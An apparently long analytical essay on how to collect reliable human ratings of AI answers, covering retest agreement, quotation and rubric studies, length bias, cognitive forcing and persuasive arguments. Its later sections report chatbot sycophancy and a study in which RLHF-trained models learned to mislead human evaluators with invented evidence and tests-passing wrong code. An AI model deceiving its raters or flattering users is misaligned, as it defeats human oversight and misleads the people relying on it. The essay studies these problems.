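If each judgment matches the person's own stable preference with probability $p = .8$, two judgments agree with probability $.64 + .04 = .68$, the rate in the retest. So 32% of judgments would switch even if nobody reflected and nobody's preference changed. The same calculation gives a $p$ of about .85 for choices people first marked "much better" and .71 for those they marked "slightly better".

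The formula depends on several assumptions:

- **Preferences are stable.** If some people really changed their minds within three days, the calculation mistakes this for randomness, and their judgments were more reliable than .8.
- **The two judgments are independent.** If people remembered their first choice and repeated it, or the same headings misled them both times, they were less reliable than .8.
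- **There are only two possible choices.** In the retest, people could also say that the answers were about the same, and this counted as a failure to repeat their first choice.

The third assumption could make a big difference. In the main study, people chose "about the same" in 148 of 821 comparisons (18%). If they did so equally often on the retest, regardless of their first choice, a $p$ of about .91 would produce 68% agreement. Only about 14% of judgments would then have switched from one answer to the other, and 18% would have changed to "about the same".

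The sample is also far too small to estimate the rate precisely. If all 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval for agreement would run from about 57% to 78%, which corresponds to a $p$ between roughly .69 and .87. The uncertainty is greater than this because the comparisons came from only ten people, and one or two erratic raters could have noticeably lowered overall agreement. The 32% figure is best treated as an illustration of how large random switching could be.

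### Telling a real change from a random one

Now suppose a survey asks people to compare two answers, gives them a deliberation prompt, and asks again. If 39% of them switch, it would be a mistake to conclude that reflection changed 39% of people's preferences. With $p$ at .8, a person whose preference really reverses will give different answers 68% of the time, and one whose preference stays the same will do so 32% of the time. If a share $r$ of preferences reverse, the total share of people who switch is:

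$$S = .32(1-r) + .68r = .32 + .36r$$

A switching rate of 39% therefore means only about 20% of preferences reversed, assuming the prompt leaves $p$ unchanged. But a prompt could also make people's judgments more or less reliable.

| What the prompt does | Share who switch |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% |
| Raises reliability from .8 to .9 | 26% |
| Lowers reliability from .8 to .7 | 38% |
| Reverses one preference in five | 39% |

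The number of people who change their answers is a poor measure of how well reflection works. A prompt that only confuses people would produce almost the same switching rate as one that reverses a fifth of their preferences, and a prompt that helps people express the preference they already have would produce less switching than no prompt.

The direction of the switches gives more information. Suppose 70 of 100 users really prefer answer A, and $p$ is .8 both times. On average, 62 will vote for A each time. About 32 will switch, 16 in each direction, so the totals stay the same. If most switches after a prompt go from B to A, random switching at a constant rate can't easily explain them. The prompt might have changed people's preferences or helped more of them notice that they preferred A all along.

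Surveys can estimate the background rate of switching by having a retest group answer twice without the prompt, but they need many more than ten people. A survey would need roughly 700 independent judgments in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between switching rates of 32% and 39%.

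## What happens when raters must justify or itemise their judgments?

Researchers also need a comparison group to tell whether having to justify ratings improves them. In one experiment with such a group, crowd workers who quoted evidence for their ratings of web pages agreed with expert assessors far more often than workers who gave only a rating. In another, lawyers were less likely to identify which of two AI answers was meant to be better when they scored each answer on a list of criteria than when they just chose between the two, although answer length may explain much of the difference. The crowd workers copied text from the page instead of explaining what they liked, and the lawyers applied criteria that other people had written, so neither experiment used a reasons prompt.

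### Quoting evidence from a web page

*Why Is That Relevant?* (McDonnell, Lease and colleagues, 2016) reported an experiment on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks. Workers read what someone was searching for, then rated a web page on a four-point scale from "definitely not relevant" to "definitely relevant". In one example, the searcher wanted to adopt a dog and the page belonged to an animal sanctuary that seemed to specialise in pigs.

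The researchers compared three versions of the task. In the first, workers only gave a rating. In the second, they also copied two or three sentences from the page that supported the rating. In the third, one worker gave a rating and a quotation, and four reviewers then saw both. Each reviewer could keep or change the rating and had to explain in writing why they agreed or disagreed.

Each version produced five ratings for each of 700 web pages. The researchers compared these ratings with those of assessors for TREC, a programme in which the US standards agency NIST evaluates search engines. A rating counted as correct if it agreed with the TREC assessors' on whether the page was relevant.

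| | Rating only | Rating and quotation | Rating and quotation, then review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, one worker | 65% | 80% | 85% (with one reviewer) |
| Correct, five workers combined | 86% | 92% | 96% (one worker and four reviewers) |
| Agreement between workers (κ) | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

The last row uses Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

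Here $P$ is the share of pairs of ratings that agree and $P_e$ is the share that would agree by chance. If workers call half of the pages relevant, $P_e$ is 0.5, so a kappa of 0.61 means two workers agree about 81% of the time and a kappa of 0.79 means they agree about 90% of the time.

The improvement from 65% to 80% came just from asking for the quotations, because the researchers ignored their content when calculating it. Workers who did at least 20 tasks took only slightly longer when they had to find a quotation, averaging 29 seconds instead of 27. But their times fell more slowly over the first few tasks with quotations, so a user who rates a single AI answer would probably notice the extra work. In an earlier study (Zaidan et al., 2007), people who highlighted the words that supported their ratings of film reviews took twice as long.

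Some of the reported figures are hard to reconcile. If two workers agree 81% of the time but each is right only 65% of the time, they must often make the same mistake, and voting doesn't remove shared mistakes. I calculate that a simple majority of five such workers could be right on at most about 78% of pages, but the reported figure is 84%. The researchers combined the ratings on the four-step scale before reducing them to two categories, which may account for some of the gap. The figures for workers who gave quotations have the same problem, so the exact numbers may be unreliable, but this is no particular reason to doubt that quotations helped.

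### Did quoting make workers think, or keep careless workers out?

Both tasks paid five cents. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) point out in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* that some workers may have expected the quotation task to be slower and avoided it, abandoned it or rushed it. If careless workers were more likely to avoid it, the quotation task would have had better workers from the start.

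Kutlu and colleagues checked whether workers' experience explained the result by reanalysing the 43% of ratings left after a data loss. Frequent workers gave a similar share of the ratings in both tasks. Their accuracy was 63% without quotations and 78.5% with them, compared with 61.5% and 74.7% for less frequent workers. Experience therefore doesn't explain the improvement, but a difference in the workers' carefulness still could.

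Even if the same people did both tasks, asking for quotations could discourage carelessness. A worker paid by the task can click at random in a second, but finding a plausible quotation for a random rating takes about as much effort as doing the job properly. This could explain why a statistical method that gives less weight to unreliable workers raised the accuracy of the combined ratings from 84% to 86% when workers gave only a rating, but left it at 92% when they also gave quotations. Kutlu and colleagues suggest that asking for quotations had already filtered out some of the poor ratings.

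The user with the loan is judging advice about her own money, so she has little reason to click at random. If quotations help mainly by discouraging carelessness, they should improve the ratings of paid strangers more than hers. But she could benefit too if they help by sending people back to the text, because she might reread answer B's claim about interest and notice that it is wrong.

### How a quotation differs from a reason for liking something

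Quoting evidence keeps raters' attention on what they are judging. A worker who calls a page relevant has to find the part that would help the searcher, which is a large part of deciding whether the page is relevant. The students in the jam study, by contrast, had to work out why they liked a taste, and they couldn't check their explanations against the jam.

A quotation is also easier to check than a comment such as "feels more helpful". A computer can confirm that the quoted words appear on the page, and another person can decide whether they support the rating. In one case, a worker marked a page "definitely not relevant" to someone who wanted to adopt a dog, but quoted a passage about dogs that needed new homes. The reviewer concluded that the rating was an accident and changed it.

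Free-form explanations have a weaker record than quotations. Kutlu and colleagues report that in a study by Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017), asking workers to justify their image labels did not by itself make the labels more accurate. Kutlu and colleagues also describe earlier work by Omar Alonso, in which many workers submitted unhelpful text when they had to leave open-ended comments. These studies used different tasks from the web page experiment, so they don't prove that quotations work better than explanations. A direct test would have the same kind of worker judge the same web pages, with some quoting from the pages and others explaining their judgments.

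Quotations also can't support every judgment. A rater can quote a passage to show that a page is relevant, but no single passage can show that it is irrelevant. Faced with this, some workers in the experiment wrote "N/A", and one copied out the meaningless Latin that web designers use as filler. The problem is reversed when raters look for mistakes in AI answers. The loan user can quote the sentence in answer B that gets the interest wrong, but no quotation can prove that answer A has no mistakes. A form that asks for evidence might therefore work better if it asked for the most doubtful claim in each answer rather than for proof that the chosen answer is good.

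In 2016, discarding ratings whose quotations didn't resemble other workers' quotations raised the accuracy of the combined ratings from 92% to 96%. In the same group's 2018 follow-up, this method lowered accuracy, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on one experiment. The studies differed in several ways, and Kutlu and colleagues say the disagreement needs more research.

### Arguing before settling on an answer

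In the two-stage version of the web page task, reviewers explained their decisions but never spoke to the first worker. *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) let workers argue with each other in a live chat. Each worker first answered a question alone and could write a justification. The system then paired workers who had given different answers. They could respond to each other's points for as long as they liked, change their answers, or end the discussion if they thought it was not making progress.

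One task was to decide whether a sentence supported a claim, for example that a person had lived in a certain place. The other used Codenames, a word-association game, and each question had many possible answers. The researchers compared live argument with MicroTalk, an earlier system by Drapeau and colleagues (2016). In MicroTalk, workers answer a question, justify their answer, read someone else's argument for the opposite answer, and then decide whether to change their minds.

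| Task and method | Change in individual accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judging claims, one written counterargument (MicroTalk) | Up 6.8 percentage points |
| Judging claims, live argument (Cicero) | Up 16.7 percentage points |
| Codenames, live argument (Cicero) | From 66.7% to 98.8% |

MicroTalk wasn't practical for Codenames, because workers would have had to write a counterargument to every other possible answer in advance.

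Reflection explains only part of these large improvements. A worker who is paired with someone learns that at least one other person disagrees, and that person may have noticed something she missed. The partners could also quote the rules of the task to each other. After early trials in which workers argued badly, Chen, Bragg and colleagues added more training. They also divided the instructions for judging claims into five rules with short names, because arguments that referred to the instructions were more persuasive.

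Many of Cicero's workers abandoned answers they had already committed to, although Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people tend to defend a judgment once they have committed to it. Perhaps people give up a position more easily when a partner can point to a rule that settles the matter.

Questions about preference rarely have such a rule. A partner might help the loan user by showing her that answer B has the interest wrong. But if they argue about how much cash she should keep for emergencies, the more articulate of the two may win, regardless of what suits her better. Argument also costs more than asking for a rating, because both workers have to be online at once and one may have to wait for the other. Even MicroTalk's simpler method gave less accurate results than spending the same budget on more ratings.

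### Justifications that come with AI ratings

For NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset, Wang and colleagues asked every rater to justify each choice in writing. We can't tell from these justifications alone whether writing them helped, because no group made the same comparisons without writing any.

If many justifications mention accuracy, raters may have checked the facts because they knew they would have to explain themselves. Accuracy may also have mattered just as much to them before anyone asked, or they may have cited it because it sounds like a respectable reason for choosing the answer they happened to like. The experiments on stockings and swapped photographs give good reason to take the last possibility seriously.

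The justifications also did not stop length from misleading the reward model trained on the English ratings. Without justifications, the ratings might have been even more biased towards length, or less biased if writing justifications led raters to notice how thorough the long answers looked. Only a comparison group of raters who wrote no justifications could show which.

Even if writing justifications does not improve the ratings, the justifications can help a developer check and interpret a dataset. The developer can look for explanations that contradict the ratings, or find out that two raters disagree because one cared about correct code and the other about clear comments.

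### Scoring legal answers on a rubric

A rubric changes the rater's task more than a justification does, because it replaces the overall judgment. *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested rubrics against pairwise comparisons in an experiment with 51 lawyers, who had a median of ten years' experience. The lawyers judged AI answers to 30 legal tasks, such as revising a contract clause to favour a client or preparing interview questions.

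The tasks came from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. Legal experts had written a separate rubric for each task, and most rubrics had 5 to 24 criteria. An answer could gain points for including something important and lose points for irrelevant or made-up material.

The researchers told one AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write answers at three levels of quality, which they called excellent, good and intermediate. The instructions set the level for six aspects of each answer, including precision, completeness and the handling of ambiguity. The model wrote 50 answers at each level for each task, so that the results wouldn't depend on one unusually good or bad answer. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience reviewed different ways of varying quality and judged that this one produced realistic differences.

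Each lawyer alternated between the two methods from task to task. On a rubric task, she scored one answer from each level. On a comparison task, she picked the better answer in each of the three possible pairs.

| | Rubric scores | Pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| How often the intended better answer won (chance is 50%) | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order, after combining lawyers' judgments | 0.15 | 0.91 |
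| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The difference in the first row is 12.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 18.6). The gap looks much bigger in the second row because that row combines many lawyers' judgments. About 17 lawyers made each type of comparison on each task. If each has a 66.9% chance of picking the intended better answer and they judge independently, a majority will pick it about 93% of the time. So comparisons can give an almost perfect combined ranking even though a single lawyer is wrong about a third of the time.

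Combining several lawyers' rubric scores averages out individual mistakes, but it helps much less when the rubric favours the worse answer or barely distinguishes the answers, because every lawyer applies the same criteria. Even the combined rubric scores put excellent answers above good ones in only 53% of tasks.

### Why did the rubrics do worse?

The lawyers' total rubric scores varied widely, so they weren't giving every answer full marks. But individual criteria rarely distinguished between answers of different quality. When Yang and colleagues compared excellent answers with intermediate ones, both got the same number of points on a criterion 75% of the time. The excellent answer got more points 14% of the time and fewer 10.5% of the time.

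The better options stood out less when people considered many attributes separately, as with the students who evaluated every piece of information about a course. Unlike the students, the lawyers had expert criteria, but they could have applied them perfectly and still produced a poor ranking if the criteria missed what made one answer better than another.

A rubric for the loan answers could fail in the same way. Suppose each answer gets one point for each of six things.

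| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a clear recommendation | 1 | 1 |
| Explains the recommendation | 1 | 1 |
| Compares the interest correctly | 1 | 0 |
| Considers emergencies | 0 | 1 |
| Has helpful headings | 0 | 1 |
| Is friendly | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 5 |

Answer B wins even though the rater noticed its most serious mistake. If comparing the interest correctly earned four points instead of one, A would win by 6 to 5. A rater making an overall judgment can decide that one mistake outweighs everything else, but a rater using a rubric can do so only if the rubric's author anticipated how serious that mistake would be.

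The experiment therefore tests particular rubrics, and others might do better. It also provides little evidence about prompts that ask raters for their reasons. The lawyers didn't have to think of their own reasons, so they couldn't settle for whatever was easiest to say, as the women in the poster study may have done.

### How much of the difference was length?

In 99.3% of the original comparisons, the answer intended to be better was also the longer one. Excellent answers were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones. A lawyer who always chose the longer answer would have scored almost perfectly, so lawyers might have done well in the comparisons partly because they liked long answers.

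To test this, Yang and colleagues brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 comparisons. They kept the excellent answer from each original pair but replaced the weaker one with a new version that was longer than the excellent answer. The excellent answers' win rate fell from 70.3% in the original comparisons to 43.7%.

The researchers used a simple model to separate length from everything else. They assumed that being longer helps the excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it:

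$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Here $L$ is the part of the advantage associated with length and $Q$ is the rest. $L$ is half the difference between the two win rates, or 13.3 percentage points. That leaves 7.0 points for $Q$ (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 13.2). About two-thirds of the excellent answers' original advantage was therefore associated with length. The model implies that the excellent answers would have won 57% of the time if all the answers had been equally long.

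That is not far from the 54.2% the rubrics achieved, so length may explain much of the comparisons' apparent superiority. But the two figures aren't directly comparable. The follow-up used fewer lawyers, left out comparisons between good and intermediate answers, and included no rubric scores for the new, longer answers. Those scores might have been higher too, since a longer answer has more chances to include something that earns a point.

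A preference for longer answers isn't always a bias. A legal memo may be longer because it covers an exception that the shorter one missed, and lengthening the weaker answers may have improved some of them. However, the size of the length gap seemed to matter little in the original comparisons. The intended better answer won 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest.

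The most experienced lawyers' results add to the doubt about what the comparisons measured. Lawyers with at least 20 years' experience chose the answer intended to be better only 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. The more experienced group had only seven lawyers, so the difference may be due to chance. If it isn't, either experience made them worse at recognising good legal work, or the answers the AI was told to make "excellent" weren't what senior lawyers consider excellent. We can't tell which from the study, because it defines quality by the instructions to the AI and has no independent record of which answers served a client better.

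### What can be said for rubrics?

Even if rubrics rank answers less well, they can show a developer what to fix, such as a missing filing deadline, which the result of a comparison alone doesn't reveal. Yang and colleagues make a similar point, and suggest that raters could use the criteria to inform a comparison instead of adding up points. The loan user might read a short list reminding her to check the interest and think about emergencies, then choose the answer she thinks is better overall. This would keep the useful reminders without fixing the weight of each criterion in advance, but the lawyers' experiment didn't test this approach.

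Other research is more favourable to rubrics as a way to train AI models. According to Yang and colleagues, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with checklists followed instructions better than those trained with reward models. Gunjal and colleagues (2026) found that in medicine and science, training with rubrics worked better than training with direct overall scores. Good criteria may be easier to find in these areas than in complicated legal work. But these studies measured how well the trained models performed, not whether itemising an answer's qualities helps a person judge it.

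Rubrics may also make raters more consistent by directing them to the same features. In the 206 cases where more than one lawyer scored the same answer, their agreement was moderate, at 0.442 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Yang and colleagues couldn't calculate this for comparisons because different lawyers almost never saw the same pair. They could only check whether each lawyer preferred the same quality level as most others who made that type of comparison, and 66.2% of the time they did.

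Raters who itemise their judgments may not judge each quality separately. Research on marking students' work has found halo effects, in which a marker's overall impression affects the scores for individual criteria. If the loan user's pleasure at answer B's compliment also raises her score for the answer's clarity, a single reaction affects several scores that look like independent evidence.

### Testing reasons on AI answers directly

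These studies don't show how asking for reasons affects ratings of AI answers, because McDonnell and colleagues' workers rated web pages, all of Wang and colleagues' raters justified their choices, and Yang and colleagues' lawyers applied criteria written by others. To test the effect, researchers would have to randomly assign raters to give reasons or not and show every group the same answers. They could separate the main explanations with four groups.

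| Group | What raters do | What the group adds |
|---|---|---|
| Rating only | Choose the better answer | A baseline |
| Reasons first | Write what they like and dislike, then choose | The effect of a reasons prompt |
| Reasons afterwards | Choose, then learn that they have to explain the choice | Reasons that can't have affected the rating |
| Evidence first | Quote the most doubtful claim in each answer, then choose | Whether looking for evidence works better than explaining a preference |

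The third group mustn't know in advance that it will be asked to explain its choices, because expecting to justify a choice can change how people make it. Its ratings should then match the first group's, apart from chance. If its reasons look just like the second group's but the two groups choose different answers, the content of people's reasons is a poor guide to whether giving them changed the choice.

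The test would also need more than one kind of question. Some pairs of answers could contain a planted mistake, to show whether raters catch more errors. Others could give advice the raters themselves asked for, so that researchers can ask weeks later whether they are still satisfied with their choice. A prompt might improve ratings of the first kind but worsen ratings of the second, and an average over both would hide this.

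To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 65% to 70%, such an experiment would need about 1,400 independent judgments in each group. Detecting an effect as big as the one from quoting web pages would take only about 140 per group.

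## Can prompts to think protect people from persuasive or flattering AI answers?

People who rate an AI answer quickly may favour it because it is long, well organised, confident or agreeable, even if it isn't right or useful. Answer B has most of these qualities, with its headings, its compliment and its false claim about interest.

Prompts to think offer some protection, but mainly when they give people something to check the answer against. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found in *To Trust or to Think* that people caught more of an AI's mistakes when they had to either answer first, request its advice or wait for it, but they did no better overall. People who can't check an answer may only go over the arguments it contains, and further arguments from an AI can make right and wrong answers harder to tell apart.

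### Do people prefer long, technical and flattering answers?

Ordinary ratings can't easily settle this, because longer answers often contain more information. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, for example making it longer without changing anything else, and then rewrote that version to remove the feature. These two rewrites formed the pair. Three people judged each pair, with 100 pairs per feature, and the majority's choice counted.

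| Exaggerated feature | How often people chose that version | How often reward models did |
|---|---|---|
| Structure, such as lists | About as often as the reward models | 89.5% |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Agreement with the user | About 50% | About as often as people |

People liked structure but mostly rejected padding and jargon. Ties left only about 90 usable pairs per feature, so the true share of choices favoring the longer answer could be from about 24% to 44%, which is still less than half.

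This seems to conflict with the lawyers' apparent preference for longer answers, but the longer legal answers may have added useful material, while the longer answers here added only words. Something similar may explain a difference in how people judged jargon. In a sample of existing preference data, when only one of two answers used jargon, people chose that answer 54.4% of the time. Jargon in ordinary answers may come with expertise and so be a reasonable clue to quality. Bharadwaj and colleagues also suggest that people notice a feature more when it is the main difference between two answers.

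The raters had to justify their choices, and the researchers warned that they would reject careless submissions. As with NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 ratings, no comparison group rated without justifying, so we can't tell whether having to justify their choices made people reject padding. The raters still favoured lists, which isn't necessarily a failure, since lists can be easier to read.

### Who is the flattery for?

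The 50% figure for flattery could mean that raters clearly preferred the flattering version in half of the pairs, or that they hardly cared either way. The raters' level of agreement suggests the second. Bharadwaj and colleagues counted a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, which gave an average of 74.1% for the flattery pairs. Three people choosing at random would average 75%, or somewhat less if they could also call a tie.

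These raters were also reading flattery meant for someone else, whereas the user with the loan receives answer B's compliment herself. A language model had written the users' opinions, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical art, and the raters had no stake in them.

People rate flattery more highly when it concerns their own lives. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues had people discuss a real conflict from their lives with an AI. Participants rated the flattering answers higher in quality, trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. OpenAI's test users likewise seemed to like the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Ratings from people paid to judge other people's conversations may therefore underestimate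 how much flattery sways users.

Users still encounter a lot of flattery from chatbots. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave four chatbots both sides of the same personal conflicts and counted how often a chatbot told both sides they were not at fault. They also measured whether the chatbots validated users or softened criticism when other people had judged the user to be in the wrong. The public versions were generally more sycophantic than the versions developers access through code, although DeepSeek's model sided with both parties much less often in its public version (43% against 82.3%). Most research on sycophancy tests the developer versions, so it may understate how much sycophancy ordinary users see. The experiment measured the chatbots' behaviour, not how users rated it.

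### Making people think before they see AI advice

Doctors sometimes use a checklist or a required pause before they settle on a diagnosis. Researchers call these *cognitive forcing functions* because they interrupt a quick judgment as someone makes it. Buçinca and colleagues applied the idea to AI advice.

The 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something that tasted similar but had less. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but it missed the main source of carbohydrate in a quarter of the meals.

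Some people saw the advice straight away. Others had to make their own choice first, click a button to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds while the AI supposedly processed the picture. The wait came before the advice, unlike a delay between reading an AI answer and rating it.

| | No AI | Advice straight away | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main source when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
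| Followed the AI's mistake | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the main source, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient for meals where the AI was wrong. But people given cognitive forcing still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show whether committing to an answer works better than waiting.

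Cognitive forcing helped a lot when the AI was wrong but made almost no difference across all meals, so it must have done some harm when the AI was right. A rough calculation from the adjusted averages in the table implies that, when the AI was right, people found the main source in about 72% of meals if they saw the advice straight away and about 67% with cognitive forcing. This suggests that some of the protection came from people ignoring good advice as well as bad.

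People also rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They trusted and liked them slightly less too, though not significantly. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they trusted and liked least. A company that chose the design users said they preferred could easily discard the one that protected them best.

### Did it help only people who enjoy thinking?

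Buçinca and colleagues also compared people who scored above and below the median on *need for cognition*, a measure of how much someone enjoys mental effort. They concluded that cognitive forcing mainly benefited the high scorers.

| When the AI was wrong | High scorers, advice straight away | High scorers, forcing | Low scorers, advice straight away | Low scorers, forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
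| Found the main source | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Also chose the best replacement | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |

The evidence for this conclusion is mixed. Both groups became much better at finding the main source of carbohydrate, and by similar amounts. Only the high scorers improved significantly at the whole task, which also required choosing the best replacement. But the published comparisons cover each group separately, so they don't show that the high scorers improved significantly more than the other group.

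The high scorers also minded the reflection more. Their trust in the AI fell from 3.89 to 3.56 out of 5, while the low scorers' trust didn't change. If a site made reflection optional and people chose by how pleasant it felt, the high scorers might be the first to turn it off, even though they benefited at least as much as anyone else.

### Doubting everything is not the same as finding mistakes

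A prompt can reduce over-reliance by making people suspicious of every answer. Suppose 75 out of 100 AI answers are right, and a rater accepts 90% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones.

| Effect of the prompt | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 70% | 75 |
| More doubt about everything | 80% | 60% | 70 |
| Better at finding mistakes | 90% | 40% | 82.5 |

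In the second row, the rater accepts fewer wrong answers but makes more mistakes overall, because most of the answers she now doubts are right. If half the answers were wrong, the same extra doubt would neither help nor hurt. General suspicion therefore does more harm as AI answers become more accurate, and an experiment that reports only how often people follow bad advice will not detect that harm.

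Extra thought doesn't always have this effect. When people had time to reconsider news headlines, they believed fewer false ones and about as many true ones. But they often had some idea of what was likely to have happened, which gave them a way to tell true headlines from false ones.

### What have later experiments found?

Later studies have looked at longer AI output rather than simple advice. Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) studied novice programmers who had to explain their reasoning step by step before receiving AI-written code. According to Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, this kept the learners mentally engaged and prevented passive copying. That is useful in a classroom, but people can engage with an answer and still misjudge it.

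Ghosh and colleagues tested whether prompts help people judge AI-written plans and drafts. Each of the 214 participants reviewed a plan and draft for five writing tasks, such as an analysis of product reviews. Three of the plans contained a planted mistake that carried over into the draft. Participants rated how ready the work was, responded to a prompt, rated it again and wrote feedback. The researchers then checked whether the feedback identified the mistake.

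One group had to work out what the AI had assumed at some step of its plan. Another picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

People prompted to look for assumptions missed the fewest mistakes, and people prompted to consider what might change (the "what if" prompt) missed the most. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. So the experiment shows that one prompt can work better than another, but not that either works better than no prompt. Participants thought the "what if" prompt was more helpful, although it had the worse results.

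In a second analysis, Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between people and tasks. They report that asking people to look for assumptions cut the odds of accurate feedback to less than half of the control group's. But before the adjustment, the group asked to look for assumptions had the highest accuracy. The adjusted analysis also makes the tasks with planted mistakes look easier than those without, while the unadjusted results show the opposite. Both contradictions would disappear if the analysis had accidentally predicted inaccurate feedback instead of accurate feedback. There may be another explanation, but until someone resolves this, the experiment is weak evidence for or against asking about assumptions.

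### When the AI supplies the arguments

Asking about assumptions helps only people who can recognise a bad one. Suppose the loan user reads in answer B that saving is the better choice because interest on savings "builds on itself", while the loan only gets smaller. She may not know what is wrong with this. If a site tells her to think carefully, she may go over the argument in front of her several times and become surer of it without ever comparing £350 with £200.

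A site could give her an argument for the other side, but arguments can sway people even on questions that need no expertise. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 plausibility ratings, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), for answers to common-sense questions. Each answer came with an AI-written argument for it, one against it, or both. One question asked where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The argument against the correct answer, "bedroom", was that people in many households share bedrooms.

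The questions came from two collections. The table shows the average ratings for the one about social situations.

| Arguments shown | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 2.34 | 1.77 |
| For the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 |
| Against the answer | 2.72 | 1.85 | 0.87 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 |

Every kind of argument narrowed the gap between correct and wrong answers. Arguments in favour made wrong answers look better but correct ones look slightly worse. Palta and colleagues suggest that an obvious fact sounds less certain when someone argues that it is plausible. Arguments against an answer lowered the ratings of correct answers more than those of wrong ones, perhaps because correct answers were rated higher to begin with. In the other collection, which tested general knowledge of everyday life, the gap shrank from 1.94 to between 1.05 and 1.46.

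The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so differences between the two groups of raters may explain part of the change. But those differences can't explain why arguments for and against had such different effects, because all the ratings with arguments came from the new study.

Prompts to consider the opposite improved people's calibration when they searched their own knowledge for opposing reasons. An AI can write an opposing reason for anything, so the existence of one isn't evidence that the answer is wrong. In the questions about social situations, showing both sides narrowed the gap almost as much as showing one side. If a site gives the loan user a polished case against answer A, the better answer, she may lose confidence in it.

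### Models that learn to get past the rater

The problem can get worse if developers train a model on the judgments of people who can't check its answers well. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether models' answers were correct. RLHF training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points for questions about long passages and 18 points for computer programs.

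The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Their programs made fewer of the common errors that people look for, and some wrong programs passed every test the evaluators had written. Nobody had told the models to deceive. If a rating process rewards any answer that the rater accepts, training can produce wrong answers that raters accept.

These models were small and are now old, so the figures don't show how often today's chatbots mislead people. But the mechanism also applies to prompts for reflection. If every rater had to find and quote the most doubtful claim in an answer, a model trained on their ratings might learn to make fewer false claims, or to make false claims that don't look doubtful. Developers would need to compare some of the ratings with correct answers to know which had happened.

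### Would more time solve the problem?

Wen and colleagues' evaluators were short of time, so having more time might protect people. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) provide some related evidence in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*. Their 393 participants played city councillors deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had polluted. They read seven documents, including a campaign pamphlet and a leaked cost estimate, and wrote an essay defending their decision.

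Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes, with access to a chatbot at the start, at the end, throughout or not at all. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and comments on whether a source was trustworthy, and lost points for mistakes.

| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Trustworthiness of documents judged correctly, 30 minutes |
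|---|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 | 37.7% |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 34.0% |
| Final third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 | 39.0% |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 44.3% |

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who got it at the end. With 30 minutes, people who started alone tended to do better, although no two groups' essay scores differed significantly. Those who started alone gained much more from the extra 20 minutes. This fits the idea behind cognitive forcing, that people think more for themselves if they start before the AI does.

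More time also made people better at judging the documents. But among people given 30 minutes, those who had the chatbot throughout were significantly worse at judging which documents to trust than those without it. Zhi and colleagues urge caution about this result because the effect was modest and the chatbot's timing made no clear difference to people's other judgments of the documents.

The experiment measured how well people evaluated pamphlets and reports, not the chatbot's answers. When the researchers tested the chatbot beforehand, they found no case where it misrepresented a document, so participants probably had few mistakes to catch. The results don't show whether an extra 20 minutes helps someone reject a fluent but wrong AI answer. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed between the groups, despite the large differences in their essays, so asking raters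 whether they thought critically isn't enough to establish whether they did.

### Which prompts supply a check?

A prompt to think makes the rater think more, but it helps her check the answer only if it gives her something from outside the answer to compare it with.

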